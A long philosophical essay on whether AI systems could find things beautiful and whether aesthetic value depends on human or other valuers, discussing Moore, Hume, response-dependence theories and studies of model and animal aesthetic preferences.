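# Whether AI Systems Could Find Things Beautiful, and Whether Aesthetic Value Depends on Human Valuers

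## Two questions about beauty, and the terms needed to ask them

Aesthetics is the branch of philosophy that deals with beauty, ugliness, taste and the value of art. The name comes from the Greek word for sensory perception. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of the Aesthetic* (2009), Alexander Baumgarten was using it by 1735, and it became common after Immanuel Kant took it up in his *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). One of the field's oldest disputes is whether beauty lies in things themselves, whatever anyone thinks of them, or in some relation between things and those who respond to them. A much newer dispute is whether software, which now scores photographs, ranks pictures and writes about their merits, could find something beautiful or could only predict what people will say.

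A woman looks at two landscape photographs, one of red sandstone cliffs under a clear sky and the other of a tidal marsh in flat grey light. She ranks the cliffs above the marsh and says that the cliff photograph is beautiful. An AI system given the same two image files ranks them in the same order and outputs the same word.

Real systems come close to this. In *Iterative Self-Improvement of Vision Language Models for Image Scoring and Self-Explanation* (2025), a model that takes in pictures and produces text gave a photograph of a red rock formation a score of 9 and produced an explanation that mentioned the contrast between the rock and the green vegetation. Full agreement with people is rarer. *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data* (2026) compared how several models and human observers ranked a set of images. For overall preference, the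 correlation between the models' rankings and the human ones ranged from 0.54 to 0.86, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. Five models (Claude, Gemini, Grok, Intern and Qwen) scored between about 0.54 and 0.64, too low to rule out chance in that test, but Claude and Qwen reached 0.93 on colourfulness. On this evidence, some models match people's judgements of colourfulness more closely than their preferences.

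Suppose, though, that the woman and the system agree completely about the cliffs. What, if anything, makes it true that the photograph is beautiful? And what would make the system's verdict its own, rather than a repetition of verdicts people have already given? The first question also applies to the woman's verdict. Hardly anyone would ask the second about her, unless she had just read a guidebook and might be repeating it.

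### Beauty and its neighbours

Aesthetic value is the worth a thing has as an object of appreciation. Beauty is its best-known form, but the philosopher King, in *Response-Dependence and Aesthetic Theory*, also counts the delicious, the funny, the charming, the elegant and the sublime as aesthetic properties. A reader can think Toni Morrison's novel *Beloved* has very great aesthetic value and still think "beautiful" is the wrong word for a book meant to horrify. The philosopher Hanson (2018), in *Moral Realism, Aesthetic Realism, and the Asymmetry Claim*, nevertheless treats "beauty" and "aesthetic value" as interchangeable, while Mole (2016), in *Real Objective Beauty*, separates them so sharply that it becomes an open question whether beauty has any value. Many late twentieth-century artists and critics suspected that it had none, and saw it as little more than superficial charm.

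Artistic merit is the worth of a thing as a work of art. The sandstone cliffs have aesthetic value but no artistic merit, since nobody made them. The photograph of them might be beautiful but still be a poor photograph, because it repeats many others taken from the same lay-by. The critic and philosopher Arthur Danto illustrated the distinction with Andy Warhol's *Brillo Boxes*, which look almost exactly like the supermarket cartons for Brillo scouring pads. Danto concluded that two things can look alike and differ in artistic value. He also held that if two things look alike, either both are beautiful or neither is. This assumes that beauty depends only on appearance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry disputes that assumption, citing David Hume, who in the eighteenth century already required critics to consider the audience for whom an artist had made the work.

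Liking is different from all of these. In Kant's example, someone who enjoys Canary wine does not think that people who dislike it are mistaken. But a person who judges something beautiful takes the opposite judgement to be incorrect, or at least worse, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* (2003). An aesthetic judgement is a judgement that something is beautiful, ugly, elegant and so on, not a report of liking. The woman may be fonder of the marsh photograph because she grew up beside that marsh, yet admit that the picture of the cliffs is more beautiful. She may keep her father's clumsy watercolour over her desk while knowing that it isn't good. Hanson points out that "It's beautiful but I don't like it" does not sound contradictory in the way that "It's true but I don't believe it" does.

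### How beauty might depend on valuers

A valuer is a being, human or not, that can value things. On one view, beauty does not depend on valuers at all. Hanson defines this view with the example of Venice. If the beauty of Venice is mind-independent, Venice would be beautiful even if nobody enjoyed or admired it, and even if perfectly placed, perfectly informed observers would not either. Observers can at best detect this beauty. It does not depend on the attitudes people actually have, those they would have under ideal conditions, or those of ideal observers.

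This is a strong claim, and two weaker ones resemble it. Almost everyone accepts that "thinking it so does not make it so", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on aesthetic judgement puts it. People look back on their teenage enthusiasms and conclude that they were wrong. But beauty could still depend on minds in some subtler way. An object's beauty could also be mind-independent even if minds helped to make the object. The cliff photograph exists because somebody chose where to stand and when to press the shutter. Hanson draws the parallel with ethics, where those who believe in mind-independent moral facts readily allow that a sharp remark was wrong because it hurt someone's feelings. They deny that anyone's approval or disapproval of the remark settles whether it was wrong.

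Most aestheticians prefer the rival view, response-dependence, which Watkins and Shelley (2012) call dominant in *Response-Dependence About Aesthetic Value*, though they argue against it. A property is response-dependent when things have it in virtue of the responses that some class of judges has, would have or ought to have. Colour is the standard model. Pettit (2003) reports in *Looks as Powers* that many philosophers count a thing as red exactly when it would look red to people with normal eyesight under normal conditions. A theory of beauty with the same form counts a thing as beautiful exactly when it would give pleasure to suitable judges under normal conditions.

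The difference between "would have" and "ought to have" separates dispositional theories of beauty from fittingness theories. King calls a theory dispositional if it treats beauty as a tendency to produce pleasure under conditions that one can describe without evaluative words (good light, working eyes, no headache). A fittingness theory holds that a thing is beautiful if pleasure is an appropriate response to it. Suppose nearly every healthy viewer in good light gets no pleasure from the marsh photograph. If those are the conditions that count, the dispositional theorist must conclude that it is not beautiful, while the fittingness theorist can answer that the viewers are missing something. The fittingness theory therefore makes better sense of widespread error, but "appropriate" is itself an evaluative word, and the theory leaves open what makes a response appropriate.

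On both theories, something can be beautiful while no one is perceiving it. A glass vase is fragile even while it sits unbroken on the shelf, because fragility depends on what would happen if someone struck it. Rockwood (2021), in *Secondary Qualities as Dispositions*, applies the point to John Locke, who wrote in the seventeenth century that the colours of porphyry, a red and white stone, "vanish" in the dark. On Rockwood's reading, Locke meant only that the stone stops producing sensations of colour. It keeps its power to produce them, and so it keeps its redness. By the same reasoning, a response-dependent theory allows that a photograph in a locked drawer can be beautiful, and so can a valley that no one has ever entered. Unseen beauty is therefore no evidence for mind-independence. To tell the two positions apart, one has to vary the responses instead of removing the audience. Suppose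 no suitable judge would be moved by the cliffs, and no judge would be making a mistake. Someone who holds that beauty is mind-independent can still call the cliffs beautiful, but a response-dependence theorist cannot.

Beauty might also be socially constructed, which means that a society's practices, institutions and status relations produce and sustain it. This claim can be weaker or stronger. Generations of railway posters and calendars may have taught people to enjoy red cliffs and hurry past marshes. That would make their taste a social product but leave open whether the taste is any good. A stronger claim is that being beautiful consists in having a status that a society confers, as being legal tender does. Constructing an idea also differs from constructing the thing the idea is about; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalistic Approaches to Social Construction* treats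 representations and human kinds or traits as different objects of construction. Social construction can also combine with response-dependence, since a society may train the judges whose responses count.

Whether the valuers must be human is a separate question, which some definitions settle without argument. King defines response-dependence in terms of human responses, and Watkins and Shelley say it is widely acknowledged that aesthetic value is human-centred. Hanson refers only to observers. The idea of a property that holds in virtue of judges' responses doesn't specify the judges' species, so excluding other animals, extraterrestrials or machines requires a further argument.

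"Realism" is the most confusing term here because philosophers use it in different ways. Writers on ethics commonly reserve it for the view that there are mind-independent facts in their field. In aesthetics, as Hanson observes, many authors who hold response-dependent theories call themselves realists, because they think it is enough that there are facts about beauty. Simoniti, however, classifies response-dependence as "non-realism". Mole uses "realism" for the thesis that talk about beauty aims at truth, and treats whether beauty is objective as a further question. From here on, "realism about beauty" means the view that there are aesthetic facts and that they are mind-independent in Hanson's strict sense. Response-dependent theories are called "response-dependent", even when their defenders call themselves realists.

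### Four senses of "finding beautiful"

The AI system in the example is a neural network, a program made of many simple arithmetic units joined by connections. A training procedure adjusts the strengths of these connections until the outputs fit a large body of examples, called the training data. A language model is a neural network that learns from text to continue text, and many such models now take in images as well. After this initial training, developers refine the model to act as an assistant, a stage that heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* calls "post-training". They often use human preference ratings, in which people score outputs or choose the better of two, and training makes the network more likely to produce outputs like those they preferred. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) examined images that people had preferred or rejected for the same caption, and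 found that the preferred ones matched the caption more closely, as measured by comparing vision networks with language networks. A person who picks one image over another may therefore be responding to its beauty, its fit to the caption, or both.

Saying that the system finds the cliff photograph beautiful could mean at least four things.

A network might be predicting human judgements. Given enough ratings, it can estimate how people will score the cliffs and the marsh without preferring either. A picture editor does the same when she picks the cliffs for a holiday brochure because they will sell, though she likes neither picture. It is also not obvious which output to treat as the network's estimate. *Lost in Read-out* (2026) asked models to rate the technical quality of photographs, then compared the stated ratings with those of a probe, a simple predictor that takes the network's internal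 activity as its input. On one collection of photographs, the two correlated at only 0.67 to 0.86. Compared with human opinion, the stated ratings gave too much weight to colour and too little to sharpness. The test concerned image quality, not beauty, but a model's stated rating of the cliffs' beauty could also differ from a probe's.

The system might have a preference. Suppose it chooses the cliffs whenever it must display one of the two photographs, regardless of how the request is worded or which file comes first, and even when it predicts that the audience would rather see the marsh. That is a stable preference rather than a forecast. It still falls short of a judgement because, like a preference for Canary wine, it may not imply that someone who chooses the marsh is wrong. King adds that preference only ranks things, so by itself it can yield "more beautiful than" but never "beautiful".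 A system could rank the cliffs above the marsh every time even when both pictures are dreary.

An AI system might judge something beautiful and give reasons. Its use of the word "beautiful" is weak evidence that it has judged, since people often say the word without judging anything. Mole gives the example of a friend who says it of a photograph of a newborn, out of sympathy. Written reasons are not much harder to produce. The image-scoring model in *Iterative Self-Improvement of Vision Language Models for Image Scoring and Self-Explanation* first gave a photograph of an ornate mask a 7, with a paragraph about its symmetry and gold decoration. After four rounds of further training, it gave the same photograph a 9, with a paragraph about its vibrant colours and gold accents. Both paragraphs read well. For the system to judge in the full sense, the reasons it gives would have to influence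 its verdict, so that a flaw in the reasons could change the verdict.

Or it might feel pleasure in the photograph. Kant required this pleasure to be disinterested, meaning that it does not come from wanting to own, use or consume the thing. If the woman delights in the cliffs only because of the price the print will fetch, her pleasure is not disinterested. Judgement can occur without any such feeling, at least on a given occasion. Exhausted or grieving, she might see that the cliffs are beautiful and feel nothing. Mole finds the same state in Hamlet, who calls man "the beauty of the world" and takes no delight in him. These cases don't settle whether a being that had never felt such pleasure could make the judgement too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on aesthetic judgement accepts that people sometimes call things beautiful on authority or by induction from past cases, but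 holds that these verdicts depend indirectly on verdicts that somebody based on feeling.

### Where the two questions meet

What a machine would need in order to know about beauty depends on what beauty is. If beauty is a disposition to please a certain kind of observer, then, as Hanson remarks, someone who is not that kind of observer can still learn what is beautiful by learning what pleases those who are, without feeling anything. On this theory, a system that only predicts could know that the cliff photograph is beautiful, but this knowledge would not make it one of the judges whose pleasure makes the photograph beautiful. If beauty is mind-independent, human ratings are at most evidence about it, and a system that disagreed with all of them might be right. If beauty is a status that a society confers, it matters whether the system takes part in the practices that confer it or only records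 them.

The question about beauty also depends on the question about minds. Suppose a system took pleasure in things, steadily and for reasons it could give, and took pleasure in the marsh photograph but not the cliffs. A realist would ask whether the system or the woman had misperceived. A response-dependence theorist would first have to decide whether the system's responses count. Defining beauty by human responses alone excludes them without giving a reason.

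## The case for beauty that needs no observer

The best-known argument that beauty matters without an audience comes from the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore. In the chapter *Hedonism* of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he asked readers to compare two worlds that nobody will ever see. He was answering Henry Sidgwick, who had denied in *Methods of Ethics* that anything could be good out of relation to "some consciousness or feeling". Sidgwick knew that people call a landscape good because it is beautiful, but he thought nobody would consider it rational to produce beauty in nature that no human being could ever contemplate. He added that people who call beauty objective usually mean that one standard of beauty is valid for all minds, not that beauty exists apart from every mind.

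### Moore's two worlds

Moore replied to Sidgwick that he did consider it rational to aim at producing beauty in nature, even if no human could ever contemplate it. He contrasted a beautiful world, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in exquisite proportion, with an ugly world that is simply a heap of filth.

1. One world is exceedingly beautiful and the other is as ugly as anyone can conceive.
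2. No human being has ever seen or could ever see either of them.
3. It is still better that the beautiful world should exist than the ugly one.
4. If nobody can see either world, the difference in value cannot come from anyone's experience of them.
5. So the existence of beauty can be good in itself, and Sidgwick was wrong to confine ultimate goods to human life.

Moore conceded that the beautiful world would be better still with people there to enjoy it, and that in any real choice the effects on conscious beings would matter more. His argument required only that the beautiful world have a small amount of value without people.

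The argument is cleaner if neither world contains a mind of any kind, which is how the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* presents it. If only human observers are excluded, the worlds could still contain flies. Flies thrive on filth, and if they feel anything, the ugly world might contain more enjoyment than the beautiful one.

Even then, readers may be supplying the missing mind themselves. Anyone who pictures the beautiful world pictures it from some viewpoint, with the sun low over the water and the colours a human eye would see. Moore encourages this by telling readers to fill one world with what they most admire and the other with what most disgusts them. They may prefer the beautiful world only because it is more pleasant to picture. That possibility makes their preference weaker evidence about a world without minds. The thought experiment is still coherent,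 since a geologist can picture the Earth before there was life without imagining anyone there to see it.

One way to test Moore's argument is to describe the two worlds as long lists of minerals and their positions. Few people would care which list described something real. Moore could answer that they do not yet know which list belongs to the beautiful world. He could draw on Hanson's general point that judging a thing requires awareness of the features that matter to the judgement, which for visual beauty include how the thing looks. The lists leave that out. But things normally look a certain way to some kind of eye, so this answer brings back an observer, or at least a possible one.

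A larger difficulty is that Moore assumed the unseen world was beautiful and asked only whether its existence was good. A dispositional theorist can grant the assumption, because the unseen mountains would still please suitable judges if there were any. Someone can therefore accept Moore's argument and still believe that beauty depends on responses. It is also consistent to believe that beauty is mind-independent but that it makes no difference whether an unseen mountain exists.

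Moore's thought experiment would bear on mind-independence only if it varied how judges would respond to the two worlds. If every suitable judge, fully informed and making no mistake, would delight in the filth and be disgusted by the mountains, would the mountain world still be the beautiful one? Some readers will say yes, but probably with less confidence than they had about Moore's original version.

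In *The Conception of Intrinsic Value*, Moore (1922) called a kind of value intrinsic if whether a thing has it, and how much, depends solely on the thing's own nature. Yellowness depends on a thing's nature in this way, since any patch exactly like a yellow one must also be yellow, even in a universe with different laws of nature. Moore thought the same was true of beauty. But a painting that pleases everyone here could have an exact duplicate that pleases nobody in a universe with different laws. So if beauty is intrinsic, it cannot consist in pleasing people.

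A value can be objective without being intrinsic. Moore's example was the theory that "better" means "better fitted to survive". Whether one type of creature is fitter than another doesn't depend on anyone's feelings, but it can change with circumstances. He suspected that people who insist beauty is objective really want it to be intrinsic.

But Moore only stated his belief that beauty is intrinsic without showing that it is, and he admitted that he could not explain the kind of necessity he had in mind. Response-dependence theorists can also answer the duplicate painting argument. Evers (2019), in *Aesthetic properties, mind-independence, and companions in guilt*, mentions a theory, discussed by the philosopher Nick Zangwill, that ties beauty to the responses of beings with the constitution people actually have. If the theory also holds the actual laws of nature fixed, a duplicate of the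 Matterhorn in a universe of mountain-haters is still beautiful, because it would please people as they actually are. Exact duplicates then always match in beauty, as Moore required, even though beauty depends on minds.

Moore kept only part of his view of the two worlds. In "The Ideal", the final chapter of *Principia Ethica*, he wrote that the mere existence of beauty has value "so small as to be negligible" compared with the consciousness of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his *Ethics* (1912) implicitly denied that beauty alone has any value. Moore thus conceded most of Sidgwick's position on the value of unseen beauty, but in his 1922 paper he still maintained that beauty is not subjective.

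Moore could concede that beauty has little or no value by itself because he thought a whole can be worth more than the sum of its parts. Suppose that admiring a mountain has a moderate value *a* by itself, and that the mountain's beauty has a value *b* that is tiny or zero. When somebody admires a beautiful mountain that really exists, the combination adds a further value *c*, for a total of *a* + *b* + *c*. The beauty is needed for *c* even if *b* is zero. For the same reason, Moore ranked a universe containing one person who forever enjoys unreal scenery well below one where the scenery is real.

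*The Ideal* also defines the beautiful as "that of which the admiring contemplation is good in itself". Under this definition, whether anyone would enjoy a thing does not settle whether it is beautiful. The definition does refer to contemplation, and so to a possible observer, but it does not require that observer to be human.

### Facts about beauty after Moore

Mole starts from Moore's paradox. "It is raining and I don't believe that it is raining" could be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it. "This is beautiful and I don't believe that it is beautiful" sounds wrong in the same way, but "This is beautiful and it fails to move me" does not. Mole concludes that calling something beautiful expresses a belief, which can be true or false, and not merely a feeling.

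Mole then argues from what someone can coherently hope. A traveller leaving her home town can judge that everything in it is familiar and hope that it will stop being familiar to her, because familiarity depends partly on her and she can change. It is much odder to judge a building beautiful and hope to stop finding it beautiful, because that looks like hoping to become mistaken. Mole concludes that beauty does not depend on the person judging in the way that familiarity does.

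This argument works well against the theory that "beautiful" means "pleasing to me", but not against the theory that beauty is whatever would please ideal critics. The ideal-critic theory also implies that a woman who stops finding a beautiful building beautiful has become mistaken, because the critics' responses would not have changed with hers. So beauty can be objective in Mole's sense and still be mind-dependent in Hanson's.

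Mole also allows the standard for "beautiful" to vary with context, as it does for "tall". Two people who disagree about the Venus de Milo may be applying different standards, and may need to agree on one before they can have a real dispute. Once they agree on a standard, whether the statue meets it depends on the statue.

In *Aesthetic non-naturalism*, Evers develops the bolder view that there are mind-independent facts about beauty. These facts are unlike anything the sciences study, because beauty causes nothing and people detect it by reasoning or insight instead of observation. Evers argues that many aestheticians should take the view seriously because they already accept what supports it. They argue about beauty, speak of knowing that the Alhambra is beautiful, and experience beauty as if it were independent of them. Evers also appeals to proofs and theories. Mathematicians call some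 proofs beautiful, but a proof is an abstract object, and it is hard to think of a natural property it could have that does not involve someone's mind.

An obvious objection is that people have to look at a painting to find out whether it is beautiful. Evers replies that they have to look to learn what the painting looks like, but that they do not learn that this appearance is beautiful through a further observation. He also has to explain why people use pleasure to judge beauty if beauty does not consist in pleasing anyone. He answers that the pleasure comes with an impression that the object merits it. This explains why people trust their pleasure, but not why the pleasure should be reliable. If beauty causes nothing, it does not cause the pleasure, so something else must explain any match between the two. Evers deliberately leaves general worries about how people could know such facts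 to the existing debate in ethics.

That debate matters here because many philosophers are moral realists. They hold that slavery would be wrong even if ideal observers approved of it, but few make a comparable claim about beauty. Hanson examines five reasons for treating the two differently and rejects them all. One is that beauty depends on colours and sounds, which may themselves depend on minds. But moral realists already accept a similar dependence, since the wrongness of a cruel remark depends on hurt feelings. Another is that beauty consists in giving pleasure to suitable observers. That would refute aesthetic realism, but it is the rival theory and needs its own argument.

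The remaining reasons concern how people judge. People can condemn an act they have only heard described, perhaps by applying a principle. They cannot tell in these ways that a painting is beautiful, and many philosophers infer that judging beauty must involve feeling. Hanson's simpler explanation is that descriptions convey what someone did much better than they convey what a painting looks like. Photographs have the opposite weakness, since a picture of Betty tripping someone up does not show whether she meant to. Judging without principles need not involve feeling either, because recognising a friend's face is not a feeling, even though people do it without inferring anything from the shape of his eyebrows.

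None of this obliges a moral realist to become a realist about beauty. Hanson claims only that those who treat the two differently should give a reason, and she allows that the lack of one might count against moral realism instead. Evers offers a reason based on his own intuitions. When someone disagrees with him about beauty, he would not call their judgement true, but it does not seem mistaken to him either. Moral disagreement feels different to him. In *Aesthetic non-naturalism* he also reports studies in which the vast majority of lay people rejected the idea that judgements of beauty and artistic merit are objective. He cautions that people may treat some of these judgements as mistaken even though they deny, when asked, that such judgements are objective.

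Evers thinks mind-independence is more plausible for artistic merit than for beauty. A listener might understand what Bach was trying to do in the *Goldberg Variations*, have no prejudice against him, and still think it a bad piece of music. Evers finds it natural to say that this listener is wrong. Merit is also easier to separate from enjoyment than beauty is. Evers quotes the philosopher Noël Carroll, who obsessively buys Stephen King's novels while judging King a bad writer. If Evers is right, the best candidate for a mind-independent aesthetic value is artistic merit, which sunsets and mountains do not have.

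### Flowers, insects and people

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch uses flowers to argue that beauty is objective. Flowers evolved to attract insects, and insects evolved to find flowers. Neither process involved people, yet people find flowers beautiful. Deutsch thinks this would be a strange coincidence unless insects and people were responding to the same objective standard.

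Deutsch's explanation is based on the difficulty of signalling between species. Within a species, males and females can evolve together towards an arbitrary signal, because the same genes pass through both. A plant and an insect share much less, so the flower needs a pattern that a very different creature can recognise and that other plants cannot easily imitate. Deutsch proposes that objectively beautiful patterns meet this need. He adds that human beings face a similar gap, because each person's mind holds so much that others do not share, and that artists therefore have reason to use the same standard.

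The coincidence has less ambitious explanations. A flower has to be visible against leaves, so it tends to have strong contrast, saturated colour and a regular outline. Many visual systems can pick out these features easily, including ones that evolved for quite different tasks, and people may enjoy them for that reason. People and bees also see flowers differently. Bees see ultraviolet light and see red poorly, so some of the markings that guide them are invisible to people.

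Being attracted to something is also different from finding it beautiful. The male túngara frog of Central America adds short "chucks" to his call, and females prefer calls that have them. So do frog-eating bats, which use the calls to find prey. We can explain this shared preference without assuming that frogs and bats share a standard of beauty.

The choice of flowers also matters. Carrion flowers attract flies by smelling of rotting flesh, and some of them look like it. They signal across the same gap between plant and insect, but most people find the smell disgusting. Deutsch could reply that these flowers imitate a signal the flies already follow, so they don't need beauty. That is fair, but it means that attracting insects does not by itself require an objective standard of beauty. Many familiar garden flowers are poor evidence because breeders selected them over generations to please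 people.

Experiments can test whether people share animals' preferences. In *Chickens prefer beautiful humans* (2002), Stefano Ghirlanda and colleagues trained chickens to peck at an average human face of one sex and not the other. The birds then favoured much the same faces as university students. Chickens have no evolved interest in human beauty, so the researchers attributed the agreement to general properties of nervous systems. The experiment used only six birds, so it shows that such agreement is possible but can't establish how common it is.

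In a much larger test, reported in *Humans share acoustic preferences with other animals* (2025), Logan James and colleagues played pairs of animal sounds from 16 species to about 4,000 people online. Earlier experiments had established which sound in each pair the animals preferred. People tended to choose the same one, and their preferences were stronger for pairs where the animals' preferences were stronger.

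This agreement supports Deutsch less than it first seems to, because the signals were mostly courtship signals, which pass between members of one species. He expects such signals to be arbitrary, so outsiders should have least reason to share the animals' taste in them. The agreement fits better with the idea that many nervous systems respond to similar features. The peacock's tail raises the same difficulty, since it evolved to impress peahens but people admire it too. An objective standard could still lie behind all these cases, but the results don't require one.

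### Can evolution and culture explain beauty away?

Critics of realism can draw a further argument from biology. Ancestors who liked places with water and trees, and avoided rotting matter, probably had better chances of surviving. Societies then taught their members to admire particular landscapes, faces and tunes. Suppose some history of this kind explains every judgement of beauty. People would then have made the same judgements whether or not anything was mind-independently beautiful, so their judgements are no evidence that anything is.

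Philosophers call this a debunking argument. It challenges our reasons for believing in mind-independent beauty, but does not prove that there is none. A room may be at 20 degrees when its thermometer is stuck at 20, but the thermometer gives no reason to think so. The argument applies easily to Moore's two worlds, since evolution could explain why we prefer rivers and trees to filth. Evers's non-naturalism is vulnerable for a different reason. On his view beauty causes nothing, but natural selection can favour sensitivity to something only if it affects survival or reproduction.

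Evers suggests a reply on the realist's behalf. Evolution might explain why people enjoy certain sights, but it is harder to see why the enjoyment comes with an impression that the sight deserves it. In ethics, sceptics can say that it was useful for people to think of moral rules as having special authority. It is less clear what anyone gained by thinking of sunsets as objectively beautiful. Evers mentions some possibilities, including that the impression helped to hold communities together, which he calls highly speculative, or that it spread from a more general capacity for evaluation. Kant offered an explanation that does not involve evolution. He thought pleasure in beauty seems to be warranted by the object because it does not come from satisfying a desire. The realist's reply is only as strong as the case against these alternatives, and Evers himself doubts that beauty seems as objective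 as the reply assumes.

Another reply starts from the fact that Monument Valley is beautiful. There is therefore at least one aesthetic fact, and a realist may be more certain of it than of any theory about where taste came from. But the example does not establish that this fact is mind-independent, since someone can accept it and still think that Monument Valley is beautiful because it would please suitable judges.

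Realists do better with tastes that evolution seems unlikely to have shaped directly, such as the taste for elegant proofs. A debunker can call this taste a by-product of other abilities, but so is the ability to do number theory, and nobody distrusts number theory for that reason. However, mathematicians can check a theorem by proving it. Someone who wants to check whether a proof is beautiful can study it longer, compare it with others and ask better-trained judges, but each of these checks ends in another judgement of taste.

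Debunking arguments are much weaker against response-dependent theories. If beauty is what pleases suitable judges, then evolution and culture helped form the responses that beauty depends on, so it is no coincidence that people's taste often matches what is beautiful.

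## Beauty as what pleases suitable judges

If beauty is what pleases suitable judges, a theory of beauty has to specify which judges are suitable. Hume made the best-known attempt in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), starting from two common opinions that seem to contradict each other.

The first is that feelings cannot be mistaken. If a thousand people hold different opinions about the height of a mountain, at most one of them is right, but they can all have different feelings about the mountain without anyone being wrong. This is because a feeling doesn't describe the mountain and only marks how the mountain and one person's mind fit together. Hume attributes the conclusion that beauty exists only in the mind to "a species of philosophy", but later in the essay he says himself that beauty belongs entirely to feeling.

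The second opinion is that some tastes are absurd. John Ogilby was a seventeenth-century poet and translator whom hardly anyone now reads. Hume thought that ranking him equal to John Milton was as absurd as claiming that a molehill is as high as the peak of Tenerife. People say that all tastes are equal when they compare works of similar quality, but they forget this when one work is much better than the other.

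Hume's solution relies on a comparison with the senses. People don't rely on a man with a fever to judge flavours or a man with jaundice to judge colours. They call the colour a thing appears to a healthy eye in daylight its true colour, even if they think colour exists only in the senses. Hume argued that, in the same way, if people with sound faculties largely agree in what they feel, their agreement can serve as a standard of beauty.

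Hume thought few people's faculties were sound enough to judge beauty, so he listed five marks of a good critic. The first is delicacy, the ability to notice small ingredients. He illustrated it with a story from *Don Quixote* in which two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a barrel of wine. Both call it good, but one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. The critic also needs practice in the art, and he must have compared many works, or he will admire trifles. He must be free from prejudice, which includes judging a work from the position of its intended audience. Finally, he needs good sense to follow how a work's parts serve its purpose. Hume called the joint verdict of such critics "the true standard of taste and beauty".

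Evers reads Hume as holding that a judgement of beauty is itself a feeling, which can meet or fail to meet Hume's standard of taste. Most later philosophers kept the standard but treated the judgement as a true or false belief about what good critics would feel.

### Judges, conditions and responses

The common form is this: *x* is beautiful if and only if judges of class *J*, in conditions *C*, respond to *x* with *R*.

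A realist could accept this sentence and hold that good judges take pleasure in all and only beautiful things because they are good at detecting beauty. A response-dependence theorist adds that the judges' responses make the thing beautiful. Hanson notes that proponents seldom argue for this added claim. It is much less obvious than the fact that beauty often pleases people.

The narrowest choice of *J* is the speaker at the moment of speaking. On this view nobody's present taste can be wrong, and van der Berg reports in *Aesthetic Hedonism and Its Critics* that few aestheticians find it attractive. Many more choose Hume's critics, understood as idealised judges whose hypothetical verdict holds for everyone. Matthen takes a position between these two in *New Prospects for Aesthetic Hedonism*. He argues that a work of art gets its aesthetic value from the responses of its intended audience,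 and that culture shapes how that audience engages with it. Two objects alike in themselves can therefore differ in aesthetic value if their audiences come from different cultures. This contradicts Moore's claim that exact duplicates must be equally beautiful. Matthen's account doesn't cover natural beauty, since a mountain has no intended audience.

The choice of *C* can change which things count as beautiful. Hume asked for a calm mind, collected thoughts and attention to the object. He also wanted critics to go over a work more than once, because the flutter of a first reading confuses judgement and some florid beauties soon pall. A song that delights people on first hearing but bores them by the tenth is beautiful if *C* specifies a first hearing, but not if it requires repeated ones. Van der Berg adds that theorists who rely on pleasure usually require it to rest on a correct understanding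 of the work. Under that requirement, if someone enjoys a funeral lament because she takes it for a drinking song, her pleasure does not count towards its beauty.

Most theorists take *R* to be pleasure. Other aesthetic properties call for other responses, such as amusement at the funny or awe at the sublime. King considers replacing pleasure with desire but doubts that there is a suitable thing to desire. People do not want to own everything they find beautiful, and some works are better for not lasting. King prefers appreciation, although this requires explaining what makes appreciation aesthetic rather than, say, moral. The choice of *R* also limits *J*, because a being that cannot feel pleasure cannot be a judge if *R* is pleasure. If *R* were merely ranking one thing above another, a sorting program might qualify as a judge.

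### What judges would feel and what they ought to feel

Dispositional theories explain beauty in terms of what suitable judges would feel, while fittingness theories explain it in terms of what it is fitting to feel. King explains the appeal of the dispositional version by moving in small steps from color to beauty. A thing is red if it looks red to normal people under normal conditions. It is bitter if it tastes bitter to them, delicious if they enjoy the taste, and beautiful if they enjoy looking at it.

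King thinks the problems for this account start with the move from "bitter" to "delicious". To find out whether a drink is bitter, a person needs a working tongue that isn't coated with toothpaste. To find out whether a dish is well balanced, she also seems to need discernment, which is hard to define without evaluative words. It would be very surprising if most normal people were wrong about which things are bitter, but they could easily be wrong about which dishes are balanced or which paintings are beautiful.

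A theory based on Hume's critics is dispositional if it lists their abilities in purely descriptive terms, but King counts it as a fittingness theory if the list includes an evaluative requirement, such as *sound* judgement. Delicacy is hard to classify as descriptive or evaluative. An experimenter could measure whether a taster detects iron in wine without deciding whether the wine is good. But Evers points out that delicacy might mean noticing specifically the differences that matter to beauty. A viewer who could tell two canvases apart by the smell of their varnish would have sharp senses, but that alone would not give them delicate taste.

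The dispositional version is attractive mainly because it makes facts about beauty into facts about psychology. Nothing mysterious has to exist, and experiments could in principle settle whether a thing is beautiful. King's example of an artwork that gets its audience to appreciate it by flattering them shows a weakness in this version. If the work is bad, a theory on which *R* is appreciation gives the wrong verdict. If the work is good, the theory gives the right verdict for the wrong reason, since more flattery would not make the work better. A fittingness theorist can say that the audience does appreciate the work but that flattery doesn't merit appreciation.

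But fittingness theories leave open what makes a response fitting, and in King's words they "only push the normativity around". If a theorist explains fittingness by natural facts, for example that well-informed people would have the response after long study, King argues that the theory turns back into a dispositional one. If fittingness cannot be explained in this way, the theory contains an unexplained fact about how people ought to respond, which is the kind of fact that many philosophers hoped to avoid by explaining beauty through responses.

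Fittingness theories also face a Euthyphro problem, named after Plato's dialogue, about which fact explains the other. A fittingness theorist has to say that the Alhambra is beautiful because it deserves appreciation, but it seems natural to say that it deserves appreciation because it is beautiful. King reports a reply by T. M. Scanlon and Richard Rowland that the building's lower-level features, such as its proportions and carved walls, explain both why it is beautiful and why appreciation is fitting. That is plausible, but a realist could give the same explanation.

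### Whose responses count?

Suppose that 90 of 100 people living today enjoy a piece of music, that 10 of 100 people living in some future century will enjoy it, and that none of 100 machines do. Let the music count as beautiful if at least half of the judges in *J* enjoy it. (Hume asked for "considerable uniformity", which is stricter but vaguer.)

| Judges who count | How many enjoy it | Verdict |
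|---|---|---|
| People alive today, whatever the date | 90 of 100 | Beautiful now and later |
| Whoever is alive at the time | 90 of 100 now, 10 of 100 later | Beautiful now, not later |
| Any competent judge, if all the people qualify and no machine does | 100 of 200 | Just beautiful |
| Any competent judge, if the machines qualify too | 100 of 300 | Not beautiful |
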